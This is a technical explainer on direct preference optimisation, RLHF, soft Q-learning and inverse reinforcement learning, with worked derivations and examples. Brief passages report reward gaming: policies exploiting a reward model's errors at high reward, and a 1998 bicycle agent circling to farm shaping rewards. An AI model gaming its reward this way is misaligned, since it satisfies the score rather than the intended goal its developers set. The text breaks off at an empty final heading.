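# Direct preference optimisation as inverse Q-learning over tokens, and the bandit view of RLHF

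## Rewards, policies and preferences in language-model training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. It adjusts the language model directly, using a single loss function computed on the pairs, without a separate model to score responses or a reinforcement learning loop. The original derivation of that loss, from 2023, treats a complete response as one action with one reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss by treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. They concluded that the numbers a language model computes before it picks the next token act as estimates of future reward. The training procedure is the same under both derivations, and researchers have since had to work out which claims about DPO need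 the token-level derivation and which already follow from the simpler one.

### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it outputs a real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant. This matters when interpreting a logit as a quantity with its own meaning.

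To write a response, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the sequence. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | s_t)

Here π is the model, y_t is the token at position t, and s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before position t. The connection between the two derivations of DPO depends almost entirely on this identity.

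The remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. An agent in a given state takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. A language model is therefore a policy, with texts as states and tokens as actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over one complete response.

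*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions of three further quantities, all based on future reward. The value V(s) is the average reward still to come from state s under the current policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same average with the next action fixed to a. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s.

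Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 times 8?", the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model has written "It is". If it continues with "56" four times in five, the value of that prefix is 0.8. The token "56" has a Q-value of 1 and an advantage of 0.2, while a wrong number has a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −0.8. The advantages, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, sum to zero, as they always do. "Soft" versions of Q and V also include a penalty for departing from a reference model, and the soft Bellman equation relates each of them to the value of the next state.

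### One response, two decision problems

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one action per context. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a sequence of actions, each leading to a new state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Text generation meets that condition trivially, since the state contains everything written so far. The same prompt and response fit both descriptions:

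| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "What is 7 times 8?", as the context | "What is 7 times 8?", as the first state |
| Action | The whole response, "It is 56" and the end token | One token: "It", then "is", then "56", then the end token |
| Decisions | One | Four |
| After an action | The episode is over | The state is the old text with the new token appended |
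| Reward | One number for the response | One number for each token, possibly zero |
| Q-value | Equal to the reward of the response | Dependent on everything that may still follow |

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy in the bandit view chooses once among about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token responses, while in the MDP it chooses among 50,000 tokens at each of four steps. The MDP's transitions are deterministic, because appending a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, whereas a robot that pushes a door may not open it.

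Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, prefer the MDP to the bandit model partly because only the MDP allows a reward in the middle of a response. They also argue that a bandit policy maps a prompt straight to a distribution over sentences, and so misses that a language model writes one token at a time. This second argument is weaker, because the chain rule of probability lets anyone rewrite a distribution over responses as a series of distributions over next tokens.

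### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO shortens an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already contains RLHF's main parts, a reward model fitted to human choices and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training procedure became the standard recipe. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this recipe used roughly 10,000 demonstrations of good answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

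Developers first fine-tune a language model on the demonstrations. A frozen copy of the result usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

Next, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. OpenAI's labellers typically ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Each pair has a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l.

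Developers then fit a reward model r to the pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a complete response. To connect the numbers with the human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the pairs. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Both derivations of DPO use this to remove a term that nobody can compute.

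Zhong and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both give a token-level version of the model in which the return replaces r(x, y), so the probability depends on the difference between two sums of token rewards. A comparison of complete responses constrains those sums but does not by itself determine how each sum is divided among the tokens.

The last step is to train the policy π to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

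where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself writes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. For one prompt it is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The positive number β sets the price of moving away.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that maximises its score alone may exploit its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where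 the score from the model used for training was too high. Larger reward models were more robust. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that using a β of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 improved training with 70-billion-parameter reward models, but not with smaller ones.

Zhong and colleagues give a second, more technical reason for the penalty. DPO depends on the best policy spreading probability over responses, and without the penalty the best policy would be deterministic, always producing the top-scoring response.

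Two algorithms do most of the work in this last step:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of every prefix, from which it computes an advantage for each token. It makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one round.
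- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without a critic: it samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token of a response then receives that one number as its advantage.

DPO replaces both the reward model and this optimisation with a classification loss on the ratios π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for the two responses in each pair.

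### A whole-response score in a token-by-token algorithm

Classical RLHF defines its reward as in a bandit problem but optimises the policy as in a token-level MDP. The InstructGPT paper calls its set-up "a bandit environment" but adds a KL penalty at each token. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) likewise treats the reward model's output as a reward for the entire summary, then maximises it with PPO, treating each token as a time step.

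PPO needs a reward at every step, and the reward model supplies one number at the end. Implementations close the gap by paying the score at the last token, T, and the penalty at every token:

- for t < T: r_t = −β log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )
- for t = T: r_T = r(x, y) − β log( π(y_T | s_T) / π_ref(y_T | s_T) )

With a score of 2, β = 0.05 and a four-token response whose log-ratios are 0.2, −0.1, 1.0 and 0.3, the token rewards are −0.01, 0.005, −0.05 and 1.985. The second token gets a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference does. Shen and colleagues note that implementations compute these rewards once, when they sample the response, and hold them fixed during later updates.

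Rafailov and colleagues write the same arrangement differently. They add β log π_ref(y_t | s_t) to each token's reward and move the rest of the penalty, −β log π(y_t | s_t), into a separate bonus for entropy, which measures the spread of the policy's distribution. The total does not change, but the reward no longer depends on the policy, which simplifies the later algebra.

They call the combination an "interesting contradiction": the reward belongs to a bandit while the value function and the optimisation go token by token. Zhong and colleagues speak of a mismatch. Both descriptions are fair, but the conflict does not reach the objective. Adding up the four rewards above gives 1.93, which is the score of 2 minus β times the summed log-ratios, 0.05 × 1.4. Because token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the response, the return always equals

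r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

and its average is exactly what the bandit formulation maximises. A perfect optimiser would reach the same policy under either description. This also depends on leaving rewards undiscounted, that is, on counting a reward at the end of a response as fully as one at the beginning. RLHF implementations nearly always do so, and Lambert defends the practice on the ground that the score judges the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to shrink the share of early tokens.

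The two descriptions do differ in how learning proceeds, and there the critic carries the load. In the multiplication example, leaving the KL term aside, the token "56" earns no reward when the model writes it. The value of the text nevertheless rises from 0.8 to 1, and that rise of 0.2 is the token's advantage. In general the advantage of a token is

A(s_t, y_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

so differences between successive values carry a score paid at the end back to the tokens that earned it. This works only as well as the critic does. In InstructGPT and in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* the critic starts out as a copy of the reward model, a network trained on complete responses, and must now judge unfinished ones. Shen and colleagues add that a critic has to match the policy in capacity, which roughly doubles memory and compute, and that it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or merely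 right-or-wrong.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the use of a single score at the end of a response. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it is one reason open-source versions of PPO do poorly, and propose giving every token a learned reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) instead favours simpler methods in the style of REINFORCE, an early algorithm that weights all the tokens of a response by the response's score, less a baseline. GRPO falls between these approaches because it gives a whole response one advantage but computes its probability ratios, and usually its KL term, token by token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) places rewards where PPO does and uses them to learn action values for tokens.

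In the 2023 derivation of DPO, the preference model, reward and optimal policy all concern complete responses, so there is no such mixture. As Rafailov and colleagues pointed out, DPO therefore had the same objective as PPO-based RLHF but was derived for a different decision problem from the one PPO solves in practice.

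## Soft Q-learning and inverse reinforcement learning before 2023

Most of the mathematics in the token-level derivation of DPO predates DPO. Researchers developed it between 1999 and 2021 while studying how rewards, values and action probabilities determine one another in problems involving bicycles, taxi routes and video games.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning is slow when rewards come late, so developers often add small rewards for progress. An agent can sometimes collect these without achieving the intended goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

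Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay and equals 1 when there is no discounting. The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with the added terms is also optimal without them, and the reverse. With γ = 1, the terms along a path from s_0 to s_T telescope, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

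[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Under potential-based shaping, a path that returns to its starting state gains no extra reward. If the final state has potential zero, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s_0), to the return of every complete path from s_0, so their ranking doesn't change. Two responses to the same prompt start from the same state, so shaping can't change the difference between their returns.

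The general proof takes one line of algebra, which Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out. The ordinary Bellman equation defines the best achievable Q-value as the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

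This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ as its solution. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change. If Φ equals the optimal value function, the shaped problem has a value of zero in every state, and each step's reward already reflects its long-term consequences. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that this state have zero potential.

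The abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also states a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

### Maximum entropy and taxi routes

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual problem backwards, inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). Real drivers don't always take the best route, so a model in which only optimal routes are possible can't fit the data. Many distributions over routes did fit the features of the observed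 ones, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. From these the researchers chose the distribution with the highest entropy, because it expresses no preference beyond what the data require. When actions have certain outcomes, it has a simple form:

P(path) ∝ exp( total reward of the path )

This formula treats a whole path as one item, just as the bandit view treats a whole response. The researchers also needed the probability of each turn, and an example in their paper shows how a careless conversion goes wrong. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the start, while the other two share a road and divide later. If a driver chooses each turn by comparing the best routes available after it, the two first turns are tied and each gets a probability of 50 per cent. The three routes then get 50, 25 and 25 per cent, whereas the path formula gives each a third.

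The two agree if the value of the shared road includes both routes that continue from it. If each route has reward R, that value is log(e^R + e^R) = R + log 2, and the odds of choosing the shared road first become two to one. The 2008 algorithm computes these sums backwards from the destination, without listing every path. On 7,403 trips held out from training, its most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance, a modest but statistically significant gain over the 77.3 per cent for a model that compares only the best continuations.

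In environments with chance events, the entropy of whole paths includes the environment's randomness, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced path entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices given what it knows when it makes them. Ziebart's thesis from the same year, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed the method at greater length, and Rafailov and colleagues cite it for their formula for the optimal policy. The two entropies lead to the same method in deterministic environments, so the distinction doesn't affect text generation.

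### The soft Bellman equation

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and adds a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises the average of

Σ_t [ r(s_t, a_t) − β log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where β sets the size of the bonus. Take the deterministic case without discounting, and let V*(s) be the best total the agent can achieve from s. Suppose V* is known for every state that can follow s, and define

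Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′)

In state s the agent must choose a distribution π over actions that maximises Σ_a π(a) [ Q*(s, a) − β log π(a) ]. To find it, write Z for Σ_a exp(Q*(s, a)/β) and p(a) for exp(Q*(s, a)/β)/Z. Then Q*(s, a) = β log p(a) + β log Z, and substitution turns the quantity to be maximised into

β log Z − β KL( π ‖ p )

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals p. This gives both the optimal policy and its value:

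π*(a | s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β )

V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q*(s, a)/β )

The policy is a softmax of the Q-values, and the value is a log-sum-exp. Putting the second formula, for the next state, into the definition of Q* gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log Σ_a′ exp( Q*(s′, a′)/β )

The value of a final state is zero, so one can solve the equation backwards from the end. If transitions are random, V*(s′) becomes an average over possible next states, and discounting multiplies it by γ.

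If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the agent takes the better one 73 per cent of the time and the state is worth 1.31, which exceeds 1 because it includes the entropy bonus. With β = 0.1, the agent takes the better action 99.995 per cent of the time and the state's value is almost exactly 1. As β shrinks to zero, the log-sum-exp becomes a maximum, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2010 that their own recursion becomes standard value iteration when a maximum replaces the log-sum-exp.

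The shaping theorem still holds after the change. If every Q-value in a state falls by Φ(s), the log-sum-exp also falls by Φ(s), so the earlier proof still works. The softmax probabilities stay the same, so shaping now preserves the entire distribution over actions, which is a stronger result than the original theorem.

### From entropy to a reference policy

RLHF penalises distance from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy, but Rafailov and colleagues turn one problem into the other by counting β log π_ref as part of the reward:

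r − β log( π / π_ref ) = ( r + β log π_ref ) − β log π

With the bracket as the reward, they reuse the formulas for π* and V* unchanged and add one term to the soft Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V*(s′)

If all rewards are zero, an agent with only an entropy bonus makes every permitted sequence of tokens equally likely, so a language model would produce gibberish. In the same case, adding the extra term makes the agent reproduce π_ref exactly.

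In the multiplication example, the reference model gives "56" a probability of 0.8 after "It is". We treat all wrong numbers as one token with probability 0.2, let the number end the response, and set β to 0.5. Then Q* is 1 + 0.5 log 0.8 = 0.89 for "56" and 0.5 log 0.2 = −0.80 for a wrong number, and the optimal policy gives "56" a probability of 0.967. The average reward rises from 0.8 under the reference model to 0.967 under the optimal policy. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.062 gives the soft value of the prefix, 0.905.

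### Path consistency learning

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and writing out Q* links a single step's reward to the values on either side of it. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the link, here without discounting, as

V*(s) − V*(s′) = r(s, a) − β log π*(a | s)

The equation holds for every action in every state, including actions that the optimal policy hardly ever takes. Adding it up along a path makes the intermediate values cancel, as the potentials did:

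V*(s_1) − V*(s_t) = Σ_i [ r(s_i, a_i) − β log π*(a_i | s_i) ], with i running from 1 to t − 1

The researchers also proved the converse, that a policy and a value function that satisfy the one-step equation for all states and actions must be optimal. Their algorithm, path consistency learning (PCL), therefore adjusts the policy and the value function to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the path equation, computed over stretches of recorded behaviour. Losses for language models have since used the same principle.

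Ordinary Q-learning can't safely use several steps at once in this way, because the rewards that follow a poor action have no fixed relation to the value of the best one. In PCL the log-probability accounts for the difference, so the training data can come from any source, including old episodes or an expert. This suits preference data, which usually consist of stored responses, some from other models. However, the converse theorem requires consistency everywhere, so a small error on a finite set of sequences doesn't guarantee a correct policy on the others.

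Nachum and colleagues also noticed that the policy and the value function don't need separate networks. A single network that outputs Q-values gives the policy through the softmax and the value through the log-sum-exp, so "the actor itself can serve as its own critic". A language model already has this form, since it outputs one logit per token and applies a softmax. PCL beat strong actor-critic and Q-learning baselines on reinforcement learning benchmarks. The researchers also warned that sampling makes the squared error a biased estimate when transitions are random. Text generation avoids this problem because its transitions are deterministic.

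According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the soft Q-learning algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) is the one-step case of PCL, and a 2018 successor called Trust-PCL replaced entropy with relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence. In that version log(π*/π_ref) takes the place of log π*. For a complete response, where the final value is zero, the path equation then becomes

return = V*(prompt) + β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

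PCL uses known rewards to find the policy, but the same equation can also be used in reverse to get information about rewards from a given policy.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine a reward

That information is incomplete. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal in the ordinary sense, so it "explains" any behaviour. Entropy regularisation narrows the possibilities, since the exact probabilities of all actions now carry information, but it leaves a gap that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured precisely. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and v its value function:

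r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers. A policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves one free number per state, which is the state's value.

The candidate rewards thus differ by shaping terms. For example, without discounting, raising v for the prefix "It is" by 5 lowers the reward of the token "is" by 5 and raises the reward of whatever token comes next by 5. These individual rewards change, but the policy and the return of any complete response that contains the prefix stay the same. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones, because an agent may choose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to, and its choices look the same in both cases.

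This doesn't matter for imitating an agent in an unchanged environment, but it does for predicting what the agent would do elsewhere or claiming that a particular token deserves credit. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Text generation doesn't readily provide either, because appending a token always has the same effect and RLHF rarely uses discounting.

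Gleave and Toyer point out that demonstrations reveal little about states the expert never visits, and that asking people to compare alternatives can fill this gap, though it takes them more mental effort. Comparisons of complete responses to one prompt still can't reveal shaping, because the added terms cancel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) develops a general framework for working out what different kinds of data reveal about a reward, and extends the 1999 theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

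### IQ-Learn and the inverse Bellman operator

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use two nested loops. The outer loop looks for a reward that favours the expert's behaviour over the learner's, and the inner loop runs reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that reward. This takes a lot of computation, and versions that train the reward and policy against each other are often unstable. Behavioural cloning avoids both loops by raising the probability of the expert's actions. But it ignores how actions affect later states, so small errors can compound once the learner reaches states unlike those in the expert's demonstrations.

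Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the inner search by learning only a Q-function. IQ-Learn's data are demonstrations, that is, sequences of states and actions from an expert, with no rewards and no rejected alternatives. Its authors set β to 1, so a Q-function immediately gives a policy, the softmax of Q, and a value, V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). Rearranging the soft Bellman equation also gives the reward:

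r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

The operation on the right is the inverse soft Bellman operator. Substituting it into the nested problem eliminates the separate reward and policy, and what remains is to maximise

E_expert[ φ( Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(s_0) ]

The first term favours Q-functions that imply high rewards for the expert's actions. The second term was originally the learner's expected reward plus entropy, which telescopes to the value of the starting state. The function φ comes from a penalty on the reward, so a penalty of α r² gives φ(r) = r − α r². The objective is concave in Q, so every local maximum is global when Q can be any function, but this is not guaranteed when Q is a neural network.

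The penalty also determines which of the many possible rewards IQ-Learn returns. With φ(r) = r, the values in the first term telescope as well, and the objective reduces to the average log-probability of the expert's actions. This is behavioural cloning, which leaves the state values undetermined. Because the penalty selects the reward, IQ-Learn doesn't overcome the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described. In experiments, its rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. On Atari games, it outperformed earlier methods by a factor of three to seven with a third of the environment steps.

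Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, Q-functions and rewards correspond one to one. A policy can still be consistent with many rewards, because adding a constant to all Q-values in a state changes the reward but not the policy. Computing the reward from Q takes only a subtraction. Computing Q from the reward requires solving the soft Bellman equation, in which Q appears on both sides. Here the proof relies on γ being less than 1, because each application of the equation then shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions by at least a factor of γ, so only one solution can exist.

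This argument fails without discounting. For example, if a state has only one action and that action leads back to the same state, the equation becomes Q = r + Q. Every Q solves it if r is 0, and none does if r is 1. With γ = 0.9, the solution is Q = 10r. The proof by Cao and colleagues uses γ < 1 for a similar purpose.

Rafailov and colleagues established the one-to-one map for language models without a discount, using the fact that a growing text never returns to an earlier state. Learning from preference pairs required a further change, because IQ-Learn does not use rejected responses. Hejna and Sadigh applied the inversion to preferences, but according to Rafailov and colleagues, their method still needed an additional reinforcement learning loop.

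## The 2023 derivation of DPO, with the whole response as one action

In May 2023 two papers from Stanford showed how to learn from preferences without an explicit reward model. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) used the inverse soft Bellman operator from IQ-Learn for robot control. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) dealt with language models and treated each response as a single action, which reduces the derivation to a few lines of algebra.

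### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective and looks for the policy that maximises it when π can be any distribution over responses. For one prompt x, the objective is the average, over responses y that π writes, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β

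The next step combines both terms into one log-ratio. Define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, so π* is a distribution. The quantity to minimise is the average of log(π/π*) − log Z(x), which is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). As with the soft policy for single steps, the minimum is at π = π*.

The optimal policy thus multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response's reward is a point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

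Researchers already knew this formula, but it was hard to use. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and even an estimate of it is expensive. The 2023 paper avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels:

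r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

The multiplication example shows this cancellation if the final number counts as the whole response. With β at 0.5 as before, Z is 6.11 and β log Z is 0.905. The optimal policy raises the probability of "56" from 0.8 to 0.967, so its log-ratio term is 0.095, and the term for a wrong number is −0.905. Adding 0.905 to each term recovers the rewards of 1 and 0. The preference model uses only the difference between the terms, which is exactly 1 with or without that addition.

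The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and fits it to the preference data by maximum likelihood:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) in place of a separate network's score. The loss has no explicit KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters through the reference model. Any policy π is optimal for its own implicit reward, so once that reward fits the preferences, no reinforcement learning is needed. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry, and Z(x) cancels there too.

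The argument assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, and that the two responses share a prompt. The equivalence with RLHF concerns the optimum, so DPO and PPO may still reach different policies when they train a real network on a finite dataset.

### What each factor of the gradient does

Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

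∇L = −β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

Gradient descent moves the model against this gradient, so the first term in the square brackets raises the probability of the preferred response and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one.

The factor σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong preference. Training normally starts from the reference model, where both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. If the model ranks the pair correctly by 2 points it drops to 0.12, and if the model ranks the pair wrongly by 2 points it rises to 0.88. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. (An appendix to the 2023 paper swaps the two responses inside σ. The main text has them in the right order.)

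β scales the whole step and also sets how quickly the weight fades. With the paper's default of 0.1, a lead of 2 points requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must have grown by a factor of about 485 million. Long responses can reach this difference through small changes per token, since 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.2 each add up to 20.

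The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with an "unlikelihood" baseline, which raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x) without the weight. On Reddit summaries, the baseline produced degenerate text, such as the word "when" repeated to the end of the output. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation. The log-probability of a rejected response can fall without limit, and the baseline does not down-weight a pair once the model ranks it correctly.

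They also tested how well DPO optimises the objective they had derived it from. GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure both reward and KL divergence. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier. Since DPO and PPO share an objective, the gap must come from how well each method optimises it. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference in about 61 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they left larger models to later work.

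### Why the derivation needs no Bellman equation

A bandit episode ends after one action, so there is no later state whose value could matter. The soft Bellman equation for a whole response reduces to

Q*(x, y) = r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x)

The second term is there only because the definition of Q* used here counts the reference policy as part of the reward. Without it, Q* equals r. The soft value of the prompt follows from the log-sum-exp formula:

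V*(x) = β log Σ_y exp( Q*(x, y)/β ) = β log Z(x)

The partition function is therefore the value of the prompt under the optimal policy, and the formula for the reward is the path equation of path consistency learning for a path of one step. In a longer problem, Q* depends on the value of the next state, which depends on further Q-values, and an algorithm has to make all of them consistent. With only one action, Q* equals the reward r, so there are no later values to reconcile. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2024 that the original derivation relies on this equality, which fails when the actions are tokens.

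The 2023 paper also uses β log Z(x) to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting this term from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but without a baseline like this, the policy gradient can have high variance. PPO implementations use a learned value function as the baseline, which can be hard to train. Some earlier work instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating the term from one sample. DPO's implicit reward already has the term subtracted.

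### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

Many reward functions lead to the same DPO solution. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if

r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since the Bradley-Terry model ignores such shifts. They also share an optimal policy: if every response to one prompt gains 5 points, Z(x) grows by a factor of exp(5/β), which cancels the same factor in the numerator of π*. Preference data can't identify which member of the class is the true reward, but training a policy doesn't require that.

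The main theorem of the 2023 paper is that every such class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this reward. The form therefore does not restrict the preferences that DPO can represent, provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

The paper also proves that each class has only one reward of this form. If two of them differed by f(x), their policies would satisfy π′(y | x) = π(y | x) exp( f(x)/β ). Both sides must sum to one over all responses, so exp( f(x)/β ) is 1 and f(x) is 0. The chosen reward satisfies

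Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) = 1

which means that every prompt has a soft value of zero. A language model meets this condition automatically because its probabilities sum to one, so DPO never has to calculate Z(x).

With this choice of zero point, implicit rewards can rank responses to one prompt, but comparing them across prompts mixes the quality of the response with the value of the prompt. In the multiplication example, the correct answer has a true reward of 1 but an implicit reward of 0.095, because the reference model already gave that answer most of the time. On a harder question, the same true reward could correspond to a much larger implicit reward. The 2024 derivation needs a wider equivalence class, in which rewards may also differ by functions of unfinished responses.

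### Inverse Preference Learning

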